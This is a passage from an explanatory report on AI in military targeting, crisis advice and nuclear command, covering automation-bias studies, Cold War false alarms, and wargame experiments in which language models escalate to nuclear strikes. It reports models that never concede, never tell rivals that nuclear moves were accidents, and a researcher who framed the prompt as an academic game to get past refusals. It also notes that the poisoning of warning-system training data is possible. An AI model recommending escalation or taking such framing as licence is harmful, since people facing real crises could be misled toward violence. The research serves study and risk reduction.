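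Colin Holbrook and colleagues found a larger effect in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). More than 500 people took part in two simulations of drone warfare. They saw a rapid series of images, judged whether a target was an enemy or a civilian, and then heard a robot's opinion. The robot's answers were random, and the researchers had warned participants that it could be wrong. When it disagreed with them, participants changed their minds more often than not. Their accuracy fell from roughly 70 per cent to about 50 per cent, the level expected from guessing.

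People can also miss problems that a machine fails to flag. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored instruments in a simulated cockpit, some of them with an automated aid that usually alerted them to problems. When the aid gave no alert, the students who had it noticed 59 per cent of the events, compared with 97 per cent for students working without one.

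There is contrary evidence from civilian government. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023, with about 2,850 participants, nearly half of them civil servants. Participants were no more willing to follow an algorithm's prediction than the same prediction from a human expert. Perhaps people defer too readily to any advice that looks expert, whatever its source.

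None of these studies used a working intelligence staff, with colleagues to consult and careers at risk, so the percentages can't be applied to a military headquarters. The studies are also relevant only to the analyst in the ship case, who may well have shown automation bias. The commanders apparently did not know that a machine had produced the claim, so their mistake was to trust an official report, as they do every day. Training them to be wary of AI would not have helped unless the report disclosed that AI had been used.

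### Why most alarms about rare threats are false

Even a very accurate tool produces mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a tool screens 100,000 ships' manifests, 10 of which conceal dangerous cargo. It catches 99 per cent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. It would then flag about 110 manifests, of which about 100 would be harmless.

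| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 9.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Harmless | 100 | 99,890 | 99,990 |
| Total | about 110 | about 99,890 | 100,000 |

Only about 10 of the roughly 110 flagged manifests are dangerous, so a flag is correct about 9 per cent of the time. An officer who knows only that the tool is "99 per cent accurate" could easily assume that each flag is almost certainly correct.

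The flags are still valuable. A flagged manifest has about a one in eleven chance of being dangerous, compared with one in 10,000 before the tool ran. That is ample reason to inspect the cargo again, but a poor basis for sending an armed team. If a reviewer compares the flags with other evidence, clears nine out of ten false alarms and keeps all the true ones, about 20 flags remain and half of them are right. If the reviewer approves nearly every flag, only about 9 per cent of those approved are right, even if several people sign the report.

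The system in the ship case was a chatbot that answered questions about one manifest, not a screening tool with a published error rate. The base-rate arithmetic still applies, because very few merchant ships carry parts of nuclear weapons. The claim that one does therefore needs much stronger evidence than the claim that it carries machine tools.

### RYAN and the Soviet fear of attack

Leaders relied on computers to warn them of attack long before language models existed. In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence and security service, launched a worldwide programme called RYAN, from the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack", to detect American preparations for a surprise nuclear strike. The KGB's chairman, Yuri Andropov, considered such a strike a real possibility.

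A computer model supported the effort. It used about 40,000 weighted military, political and economic factors, according to a secret 1990 review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, declassified in 2015. The model measured Soviet power against American power, which the KGB had fixed at 100. Soviet experts thought their country would be safe at 60 or above and in danger of a first strike if the figure fell towards 40. The Soviet figure had dropped to 45 by 1984.

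The figure was less objective than it looked, because people had chosen the factors and their weights. They had also assumed that the United States would be tempted to attack once it was far enough ahead. If that assumption was wrong, better data on the balance of power could not have corrected it. A falling score showed at most that the Soviet Union was getting weaker, but leaders who already feared an attack could take it as a sign that one was approaching.

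The reporting that accompanied the model had similar faults. The KGB told its officers abroad to watch for signs of preparation such as lights burning late in government buildings. It asked the London station to track the price paid to blood donors, apparently unaware that British donors are not paid. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for British intelligence, said later that he and his colleagues did not believe in the threat but sent alarming details because Moscow had asked for them. Moscow then treated these reports as grounds for more concern.

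Historians disagree about how dangerous this became. The 1990 review concluded that the Soviet leadership's fear was genuine and that the United States might have put relations on a hair trigger during Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983. The historian Simon Miles has since argued, partly from Eastern European archives, that Soviet leaders did not expect an attack that month. The computer's influence is also hard to separate from that of Andropov's existing beliefs. Still, RYAN shows that a machine can reinforce a leader's fear without producing any false facts, if the people who build it and supply its data share that fear. A language model could do this more easily, because an official can ask it a leading question in plain words and get a fluent answer within seconds.

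### The school in Minab

Unlike in the ship case, no check stopped the strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reported that the military used AI to choose targets on a large scale in the campaign and missed a note that one of them was a school. The public evidence therefore supports the claim that information that should have prevented the strike existed but the process did not get it to anyone who acted on it. This is a narrower claim than the critics' charge of overreliance on AI.

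It is much less clear that AI caused this failure. No public record shows whether Maven proposed the building or the building came from an older list compiled by people. If analysts had listed the site years earlier and nobody reread the file, the same strike could have happened without AI. If the software ranked the building as a target and left the note off the screen, the case would resemble the cockpit experiment, where people overlooked what their aid did not report. AI may also have contributed indirectly by producing targets faster than staff could review them.

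Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, held people responsible, telling the *Los Angeles Times* that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also called targeting a dying career field after two decades in which the armed forces concentrated on counterterrorism, and said that as early as 2017 he could hardly find people to fill the jobs. His account weakens the claim that AI ruined a careful system, because the system was already short of skilled people. But the shortage also gives a command more reason to rely on software.

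An investigator with access to the target's file could settle much of this. The file should show who nominated the building, when someone last reviewed it and which system displayed it to the officer who approved the strike. Until the Pentagon releases those details, it is reasonable to call Minab a failure of verification in a campaign that used AI heavily, but there isn't enough evidence to call it an AI error.

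### Would people make fewer mistakes?

Defenders of these tools can fairly reply that people have always misidentified targets, and that no chatbot was involved in the *Yinhe* affair. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board, after the ship's crew mistook the plane for a fighter. The ship's combat system had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing, but sailors under stress reported that it was descending towards them. If the crew had paid more attention to the system's data, they might not have shot the airliner down.

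The opposite happened in March 2003, when an American Patriot air-defence battery identified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen. Ten days later another Patriot shot down an American Navy jet and killed its pilot. In each of these cases, as on the *Vincennes*, the crew needed a quick way to check their belief against independent information, but they either lacked one or didn't use it. The cases don't show whether people or machines are more reliable.

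AI may also find things that people would miss. In August 2026 Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of Special Operations Command, said that faster AI-enabled analysis had made possible missions that could not have happened years ago, according to Defense One (2026). Bradley commands the organisation whose analyst wrote the false report on the Chinese ship, and he has an interest in defending its tools, but his claim is plausible because no staff could read every intercept. In the same speech he warned that adversaries' use of simple AI tools was undermining leaders' confidence in digital information.

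A tool with a lower error rate than human analysts can still make more mistakes in total if it checks more items. In the illustrative manifest example, analysts might have time to read only 2,000 of the 100,000 manifests, picked at random, and wrongly flag 1 per cent of them. They would raise 20 false alarms, and their sample would have roughly a one in five chance of including any of the 10 dangerous ships. The tool has a tenth of their error rate but raises 100 false alarms because it reads every manifest. It also finds nearly all of the dangerous ships. Whether that is an improvement depends on what happens after a flag. If each flag leads to a phone call and a second look at the documents, the tool is clearly better. If many lead to armed boardings, the harm from five times as many false alarms could outweigh the benefit of finding more dangerous ships.

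The reply is therefore strongest where someone has measured a tool's error rate and staff can check its results by other means. American practice does not reliably meet either condition. Hindustan Times, citing CNN, reports that different parts of the armed forces and the intelligence community use different systems under different safety rules, with no single standard for verifying AI output. One of CNN's sources said there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths or friendly fire.

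A basic standard could require a label on any report containing AI-generated findings and a link from each important claim to the original document or intercept. These requirements would not have to slow every report down, and they would let an officer demand that a person read the originals before anyone uses force. In the ship case, officials discovered the mistake when they examined the underlying intelligence, which the military had held from the start.

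## Do language models push simulated crises towards war?

A language model can give an official accurate facts and still mislead them by recommending a more violent response than the situation calls for. Researchers study this with wargames, in which players act for states or commanders in an invented conflict, and with written crisis scenarios that offer a fixed set of responses.

The results vary widely with the design of the test. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models what a state should do in dozens of crises. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, put the same model in a game that it could win at once with a nuclear strike, and it launched one in at least 93 per cent of runs. Most of the debate about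 these experiments is over which of them, if any, resembles a real crisis.

### The first experiments

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had language models govern eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. In each run, a single model played all eight. Every day it chose from 27 actions for each country, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. A separate model described the consequences. Some runs began quietly, while others opened with an invasion or a cyberattack. The researchers scored each action by how much it escalated the conflict.

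All five models escalated to some degree, sometimes suddenly and in ways the researchers found hard to predict. Countries built up arms against one another and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

Elbaum and Panter (2025) point out in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* that a raw version of GPT-4 escalated the most of the five models tested. It was the only one without reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to produce the kind they prefer. Developers have since replaced all five models, so the study that tested them is now mainly of historical interest.

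In *Human vs. Machine*, a paper for a 2024 conference on AI, ethics and society, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with human players, which Rivera's team had not done. Lamparth's team ran a fictional crisis between the United States and China with 214 national security experts, then had language models simulate the same teams. Jensen and colleagues note that the game had no nuclear options. The models and the experts agreed on the broad course of action but differed on many particular choices, and the models could be more aggressive.

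When the researchers had a model write out the discussion among team members, the simulated teams also argued much less than real ones. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the decisions. A planner who uses a model to simulate an argument within a hostile cabinet may therefore get much the same view from every member.

### Payne's nuclear tournament

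The experiment that drew the most attention came from King's College London in February 2026. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play against each other as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns in all. The two states loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, one with more nuclear weapons and the other with a larger army.

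In each turn, each model assessed the situation in writing and predicted its rival's next move. It then announced what it intended to do and privately chose its actual move. Both sides moved at the same time. Payne could measure bluffing by comparing the announcements with the actions. Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time at low levels of conflict, but once it moved to nuclear options it usually went further than it had announced.

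The models chose from 30 options, described in words. Payne gave each option a number that the models could not see, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Eight options were concessions, and one returned all forces to their starting positions. The lowest nuclear option, at 125, was to announce that the state was considering nuclear weapons. The lowest option that involved a nuclear strike was at 450.

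Payne reported how often each model reached four thresholds:

| Model | Nuclear signalling (125+) | "Tactical use" (450+) | Strategic threat (850+) | Strategic war (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The percentages come from small samples. Each model played 14 times, counting both sides of its game against itself, so GPT-5.2's 14 per cent is two cases and Gemini's 7 per cent is one.

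Press reports and the university's own announcement have confused two figures that are both 95 per cent. The first is the share of games in which both sides engaged in nuclear signalling; at least one side did so in every game. The second is the share in which at least one side reached 450 or higher on the scale. Payne calls this tactical nuclear use, but his count includes two options, at 850 and 950, that are only threats. He mentions three cases in which a player threatened a strategic strike before either side had used a nuclear weapon, so the share of games with an actual nuclear explosion may be lower than 95 per cent. All-out strategic war occurred only three times in the whole tournament.

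None of the models chose any of the eight concessions, even when they were losing badly. The mildest option they chose was a return to starting positions, which made up about 7 per cent of all choices. When they de-escalated, they fought less hard but gave nothing up. Nuclear threats also rarely made a rival back down. After a player chose an option at 450 or above, the opponent de-escalated on the next turn in only 4 of the 28 cases that Payne lists in an appendix.

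Random accidents are the part of the tournament most relevant to inadvertent escalation, in which one side makes a conflict more violent without expecting to. Whenever a model chose a nuclear option, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the game would replace it with an option one to three steps higher. Only the player who had made the move knew that the change was an accident. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. Payne's prompts invited the models to consider explaining themselves, but none ever told its rival that the move was unintended. The rivals generally treated the accidents as deliberate.

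People have sometimes handled crises better than language models do in simulations. In October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and President Kennedy wrote to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to express his regret.

### What a deadline did to GPT-5.2

Nine of Payne's games had no deadline beyond a general limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and if neither side had won outright by then, the one holding more territory won. GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. The median of its highest escalation level in each game rose from 175 to 900, or from moving tactical nuclear weapons forward to somewhere between threatening cities and preparing to strike them. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of its eight games with a deadline. Claude's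 median was about 850 in both conditions.

GPT-5.2's written reasoning fits this pattern. On the last turn of a game about a contest over mineral deposits, it wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It then chose a tactical nuclear strike and won.

Against other models, GPT-5.2 reached 450 in one of four open-ended games and in all eight games with a deadline. The sample is small, but the difference is probably not due to chance. If deadlines had no effect, a split this lopsided would occur only about once in 55 times.

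The deadline itself may not have been the cause, because the games with deadlines also had different stories. In one, Payne told the players that the side striking first "will likely survive and dominate". In another, he told them that defeat meant the destruction of their state and that "all options must be considered". He acknowledges that he can't fully separate time pressure from the rest of the scenario. The mineral contest is better evidence of the deadline's effect because its briefing did not suggest nuclear weapons, and GPT-5.2 still reached 450 or higher both times it played. But the winner took everything in that game, so the stakes may have mattered as much as the deadline.

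### Did GPT-5.2 choose all-out nuclear war?

Payne is inconsistent about whether GPT-5.2 chose strategic nuclear war in the two games where it reached that level. In the main text he writes that it never did. GPT-5.2 picked 950, a final warning, in one game and 725, a series of tactical strikes, in the other, and the accident rule raised both to 1,000, strategic nuclear war. But in several footnotes he writes that GPT-5.2 "chose Strategic Nuclear War", and two footnotes give these conflicting accounts of the same turn.

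The accident version fits the rules of the game, since 950 is one step below 1,000 and 725 is three steps below. Payne has published the code and results, so anyone with access to the turn records should be able to check this. He also gives inconsistent figures elsewhere in the preprint, with 8 comeback victories in one table and 12 in a later passage, which suggests that some text is left over from an earlier set of games.

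Payne argues that RLHF left GPT-5.2 with a final limit that it did not cross even under extreme pressure. This claim depends on the accident version being correct. In either version, the model had already chosen to use nuclear weapons or to prepare a strategic strike when it was about to lose.

### Did the game make the models aggressive?

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object to treating these contests as wargames. They write that wargames exist to study human judgement under pressure, including the reasons players give afterwards, so a game between language models gives information only about language models. This is a good reason not to use Payne's results to predict how presidents would behave. The objection is weaker if we want to know what advice a model would give an official, because that depends on the model's own behaviour.

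One proposed explanation for the escalation is that language models learn from published writing on nuclear strategy, which covers threats and resolve much more than ending a war or accepting defeat. Governments add to the imbalance because deterrence requires them to sound more willing to use nuclear weapons than they may be. Officials express their doubts in private, and those conversations rarely become training text.

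This is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation. GPT-5.2 presumably learned from the same text whichever experiment it was in, yet it almost never recommended nuclear use to Jensen and colleagues. Later training matters too, though researchers disagree about its effect. Payne suggests that RLHF accounts for GPT-5.2's restraint when there was no deadline. Panda and Reddie misread Payne as suggesting that RLHF makes models more prone to escalate. The behaviour of the raw GPT-4 in Rivera's experiment fits Payne's view, but that is a single model.

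The rules of Payne's game explain much of the aggression more simply. In each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear strikes on a rival using only conventional forces brought extra gains. Combat wore down both armies, but civilian deaths did not affect the result. Mutual destruction occurred only if both sides launched an all-out attack in the same turn, so a player could destroy the enemy's capital and still win.

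Under these rules, a player trying to win has little reason to make concessions, since conceding while the rival attacks gives up territory. The models did not see the numerical values, but they saw how territory changed after every turn and could work out which moves succeeded. Refusing to concede may therefore have been competent play. To find out whether the models would still refuse when conceding is the better move, someone would have to run the game with rules under which a small concession avoids a very large loss.

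### The same models in other tests

In Touchent's experiment, nine models each advised a nuclear-armed country on the last move of a contest with a country that had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. The adviser's country was losing in one version, level in another, and comfortably ahead in a third. Launching a nuclear strike would win in every version, but it was not always needed. The instructions said that the leadership expected to win and did not mention civilians. Touchent presented the task as an academic game because several models refused to answer a direct question about launching a nuclear strike.

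GPT-5.2 and three other models launched in nearly every run, even when victory was already certain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more restrained, and its choices depended on the language. When its country was already winning, it launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none in Japanese.

A further test suggested that the language the model reasoned in mattered more than the language of the question. When Touchent gave Claude the English version with an added instruction to reason in English, the launch rate rose from 40 to 93 per cent. With an instruction to reason in Japanese instead, it was 37 per cent. Touchent's explanation is that Japanese writing associates nuclear weapons with their victims. This fits the moral language in many of the Japanese answers but remains a conjecture. The rise to 93 per cent is more troubling for anyone who relies on a model, because the instruction that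 caused it did not mention war.

Jensen and his co-authors, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the AI company Scale AI, tested models without a contest, so no answer was scored or counted as winning. Specialists in international relations wrote 76 escalation scenarios, and the researchers varied the wording and the country making the decision. The models recommended one of five responses: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Each model answered every prompt five times.

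GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 experiments:

| Test | Task | GPT-5.2's result |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a nuclear power for up to 40 turns | Reached 450 or higher in 1 of 6 seats |
| Payne, with a deadline | Lead a nuclear power, with a limit of 12 to 20 turns | Reached 450 or higher in 8 of 8 seats |
| Touchent | Advise on a final move that wins at once | Launched in 93 to 100% of runs |
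| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five responses to a crisis | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers |

The low rate in the last row is only partly reassuring. The eight models recommended nuclear threats much more often than nuclear use, in 8 to 22 per cent of answers depending on the model. A crisis also involves many decisions. If a model had a 10 per cent chance of recommending a nuclear threat each time an official consulted it, and the answers were independent, the chance of at least one such recommendation in ten consultations would be about 65 per cent.

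The answers were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. On 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, though only the order of the options had changed. An official who asked once would not see this variation, but could probably get the answer he wanted by asking repeatedly. A model can also be consistent without being cautious. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent of the eight on these prompts, and it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of answers.

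The models recommended nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when they advised North Korea, compared with about 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, since some states do threaten early nuclear use. But if American analysts used a model to predict North Korean decisions, it might overstate the likelihood of an attack, and they would have no simple way to tell whether the prediction reflected North Korean doctrine or a stereotype.

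### Which findings hold up

The experiments don't show that language models generally tend towards nuclear war. Payne's near-universal nuclear use came from games that rewarded escalation, and it disappeared when models answered separate questions with no contest to win. The finding that models never made concessions has the same weakness.

There is much stronger evidence that models are highly sensitive to how a crisis is presented, because the finding appears in several unrelated designs. Payne found it with deadlines and Touchent with language. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a dispute over Greenland, and the rate of escalation across eight models rose from 10.7 to 28.6 per cent when the scenario emphasised coercion. Jensen's team saw a smaller effect when they told models that the state's survival was at stake and raised a strategic nuclear strike as a possible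 response. This increased nuclear recommendations by 4 to 8 percentage points for three models and made no significant difference for the other five.

This matters in a real emergency because officials would probably describe the situation in these terms. A staff officer who believes the country has an hour to act will write that in the prompt. If the officer is wrong, the model may recommend something that fits the officer's fear better than the facts.

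The differences between models are also well supported, but hard to apply. Claude issued the most strategic threats in Payne's tournament, yet a later Claude model was among the least forceful in Jensen's escalation scenarios. A department could not choose a safe model from either ranking alone. It would have to test the exact version it planned to use, with its own instructions and documents, and test it again after every update.

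### Attempts to reduce escalation

Elbaum and Panter tested whether changes that any user could make would reduce a model's tendency to escalate. They reran the neutral version of Rivera's game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, which they expected to be hard to restrain. Instructing it to think about ways to de-escalate before acting cut the average escalation score by 57 per cent. Lowering the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's answers, cut it by up to 48 per cent. Giving it a 50-word summary of research on escalation cut it by only 8 per cent.

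The researchers concluded that calls to restrict such models in national security work were premature. Their results support a more modest claim, because each treatment had only ten runs, in one scenario with one model, and they did not measure whether the calmer countries still achieved their aims. Lowering the temperature also makes a model choose its most likely answer more often, which helps only if that answer is sensible.

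A larger problem is that the person seeking advice controls the instruction. If fewer than 50 words can make a model more cautious, a similar number could presumably make it more aggressive. Touchent's single sentence about reasoning in English accidentally had that effect. An agency could prevent users from changing the wording, but somebody would still have to decide how cautious the advice should be. More caution is not necessarily safer, since GPT-5.2's restraint in Payne's open-ended games only encouraged its rivals to attack.

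### Models as advisers to people

In Payne's tournament the models played the leaders. Governments are much more likely to use them as advisers, and how a model's recommendation affects a person's decision is the least studied part of the problem. Jensen and colleagues leave that question to future research. They also leave for later the work of putting the same scenarios to human experts. Without the experts' answers, nobody can say whether a model that recommends a nuclear threat in 8 or 22 per cent of cases does so more or less often than a human staff would.

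A direct test would give teams of officials the same simulated crisis, provide a model's advice to only some of them, and compare their decisions. Some teams should receive deliberately aggressive advice, to see how often they reject it. Officials might immediately dismiss a recommendation to use nuclear weapons, in which case the models' worst answers would do little damage. But automation bias could lead them to accept a model's judgement too easily, especially near a deadline.

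Advice can influence a decision even when the leader rejects it. A president who rejects a suggested nuclear threat and picks the conventional strike listed below it may feel he has been moderate. Jensen and his co-authors worry that tools which suggest nuclear threats so readily could help make such threats seem normal.

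## What does AI change in nuclear warning and command?

GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive in Payne's tournament when the game had a deadline, and leaders responding to a real nuclear warning would also face a deadline. A long-range missile fired from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States. A president who wanted to launch America's land-based missiles before the attack destroyed them would have to decide well within that time.

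Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures, sensors and communications that a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and transmit or withhold the order. American planners want the weapons always to work when the president orders their use and never to work otherwise. These aims conflict because every check against an unauthorised launch can also delay an authorised one. No government has publicly given an AI system authority to launch. AI is more likely to change what leaders believe about an attack and how much time they have to question that belief.

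### From detection to launch

In *On the Precipice*, Hays (2026) puts the warning time at 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental attack and only minutes for missiles fired from a submarine or a nearby region. No official minute-by-minute timetable is public, so the one below combines his account with estimates by the late Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who studied nuclear command for decades. Every figure in it is approximate.

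| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0–1 | Infrared satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines |
| 1–4 | Warning crews check their sensors and judge whether the attack is real |
| 4–10 | Officers confer, reach the president and describe the options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars pick up the warheads as they rise above the horizon |
| 25 | Last moment for an order that would get land-based missiles out in time |
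| 30 | The first warheads land |

The officers first confer to assess the warning data. If the evidence gets stronger, they hold a missile attack conference to confirm the details and settle the response, then an execution conference to oversee the order. The president proves his identity with codes from a card he carries and chooses among prepared options. The Pentagon's command centre turns his choice into a short encrypted message, which launch crews check against sealed codes. At least two people must act together to fire. Bombers can turn back, but nobody can recall or disable a land-based missile in flight.

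On these figures, a president would have 10 to 15 minutes to order a launch after receiving evidence from both satellites and radar. A submarine attack could leave far less time. If the missile takes 12 minutes to arrive, crews need four to assess it, and the order needs five to take effect, three minutes remain for everything else. President Reagan complained in his memoirs that he would have six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar scope.

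A president can also choose to wait. The United States deliberately does not say whether it would launch on warning, after the first explosions or after the whole attack. American submarines at sea would probably survive, so the country could still retaliate after waiting. The deadline applies to the missiles in silos and to the president. An attack on Washington could kill the only person with authority to give the order, which is partly why continuity plans exist.

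### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) showed a large Soviet missile attack. A training tape had fed a simulated attack into the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles, and did not escalate to a missile attack conference.

On 3 June 1980, American displays showed two incoming missiles, then hundreds, and bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers kept changing and differed from one command post to another, while the sensors detected nothing. Engineers later traced the fault to a computer chip.

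The Soviet Union had its own false alarm on 26 September 1983, when a new satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles and that he did not trust the new system. Ground radars never confirmed the launches. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for rocket engines.

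The Americans ended their alarms by comparing the displays with independent sensors. Petrov had to report before radar could confirm or rule out an attack, so he relied on his own idea of what a real attack would look like. After the two American alarms, the Department of Defense issued guidance calling for two independent sources that use different physical principles, such as infrared and radar.

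### Where AI is in use or under discussion

Specialists disagree about whether AI is already part of nuclear command, mostly because they use the term differently. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), based on a workshop of 30 specialists, describes older, rule-based AI that already combines data for early warning. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), the first head of Project Maven, saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. American warning computers have filtered radar signals automatically since the Cold War, so the two accounts are compatible if Shanahan meant modern machine learning.

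Much of the American equipment is too old to run modern AI, but the United States is now replacing it, so designers are making choices that could last for decades. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that AI would "enable and accelerate human decision-making". He promised to keep a human in the loop for every action critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision. According to Hays, the United States has not explicitly adopted a policy of putting AI at the critical decision points.

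The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists eight areas where AI could enter nuclear systems: weapons research, monitoring, decision-making, planning, communications, maintenance, force management and force direction. The risks differ greatly. Software that predicts when an antenna will fail can do little harm, because an engineer can inspect the antenna. Hays puts automated threat assessment by opaque models in his highest category of risk, alongside launches without human authorisation.

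Hays gives communications a middle rating because AI could find working routes for messages faster than people could during an attack, but it could also accidentally leave a key decision-maker off the new route. In that case, authority would pass in practice to whoever remained connected, such as a successor in a bunker who might not know that the president was alive and trying to get through. Hays calls this "de-facto devolution".

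In an essay for the Federation of American Scientists, Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT, describes how a decision aid could grow by small steps. The president's military aide carries a printed handbook of nuclear options. Someone could put the same pages on a tablet, then link them to databases, then have software predict what the president wants to know, and finally have it recommend a course of action with arguments for and against. Each step sounds reasonable to Long, but he thinks each probably adds risk. AI could therefore gain a part in nuclear advice without anyone making a single, visible decision to give it one.

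### Warnings that are wrong or faked

A model that merges satellite and radar data could weaken the safeguard that ended the American false alarms, which is officers' ability to compare the two sources. If one model interprets both and produces a single probability of attack, a fault in that model could distort the readings from both kinds of sensor. Agencies that share a model are open to the same common-cause failure. Officers could avoid this by keeping each sensor's own result on the screen beside the merged one.

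It is hard to train a model for a nuclear attack, the event that matters most. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), an article in the online magazine AI Frontiers, points out that no data exist on fighting a nuclear war. Long replies, in effect, that warning systems have decades of data on missile launches, including tests. Those records can train a model to recognise a launch, but they can't show it what a surprise attack looks like, which Petrov's judgement depended on.

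An enemy could also tamper with the system. *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, warns that an attacker could poison the training data, altering it so that the model later misreads a chosen pattern. A nuclear rival would usually want to hide a real attack, since faking one would invite retaliation. A terrorist group or a third state might want to fake an attack to provoke that retaliation.

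Shanahan also worries about AI outside the nuclear system. A language model's summary of intelligence about a rival's submarines could reach the president's advisers unlabelled, much as the false report on the Chinese ship reached commanders. He recommends requiring anyone who uses generative AI in an assessment supporting nuclear options to disclose it.

AI might still make warning more reliable. Hays describes research on using it to tell real missiles from space debris and reflected sunlight, which caused the 1983 alarm. Long expects AI to add a modest risk of false alarms compared with the risk in today's partly automated system, though he gives no error rates. The American alarms of 1979 and 1980 are less favourable to his case because a training tape and a faulty chip caused them. Better analysis of satellite images would not have prevented them, though software that compared the displays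 with the raw sensor data might have.

Governments could test much of this without a crisis. They could run old and new systems on years of recorded sensor data, with simulated attacks and deliberate faults mixed in, and count the false alarms and missed launches. There would still be doubt about how the new system would perform against an enemy who had studied it to learn how to fool it.

### Who gets the minutes that AI saves?

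Supporters of AI in nuclear command often say it would give leaders more time. If software cut the assessment from three minutes to one, the president could have two more minutes to consult advisers or call Moscow. Hays thinks clearer warning data could allow longer conferences with more people.

However, the president might not get the extra time. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' 2025 workshop feared that a quick analysis would encourage a quick decision. An adviser who already has a ranked list of options at minute two may press for an answer at minute five. In the federation's February 2026 discussion, one panellist said that delay can calm a crisis, because messages between diplomats take time and give each side a chance to hold back.

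New weapons could also shorten the time leaders have to decide. AI Frontiers argues that hypersonic glide weapons, which use AI-enabled guidance to manoeuvre on the way to their targets, reduce it to less than ten minutes. But a rocket launches the glider, and infrared satellites can detect that launch. The glider's low flight mainly delays detection by radar, so leaders might still have early warning but lose most of the time after radar confirms it. This matters because independent confirmation is the best protection against a false alarm.

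Governments can also gain time without AI. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, urges nuclear-armed states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. A president who did not intend to launch before the first warheads landed would learn that an alarm was false when nothing exploded. Software might save two minutes, but this policy would remove the 25-minute deadline. Critics answer that the United States could lose its land-based missiles and perhaps its leaders, and would have to rely on its submarines surviving.

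### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

A second-strike force is the part of an arsenal that can survive an attack and retaliate. States protect it by hiding it, usually in submarines or on mobile launchers. Leaders who trust their hidden weapons to survive can wait out an ambiguous warning. Shanahan considers AI that could reliably find these weapons especially destabilising, because leaders who expect to lose them have a reason to use them first.

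AI would help mainly by searching through images and recordings. A satellite company may photograph a region every day, but nobody can examine every road in the pictures for a launcher under a tarpaulin. Software can compare the pictures, learn a unit's habits and suggest where the unit will go next. At sea, software could look for faint patterns in recordings from many underwater microphones.

A small improvement in tracking mobile launchers can greatly increase a rival's chance of disarming a state. Suppose a state has 50 launchers and its rival can find and destroy each with a probability of 90 per cent, independently of the others. On average five launchers survive, and the chance that none does is about 0.5 per cent. If the probability of destroying each launcher rises to 99 per cent, the chance that none survives is about 60 per cent.

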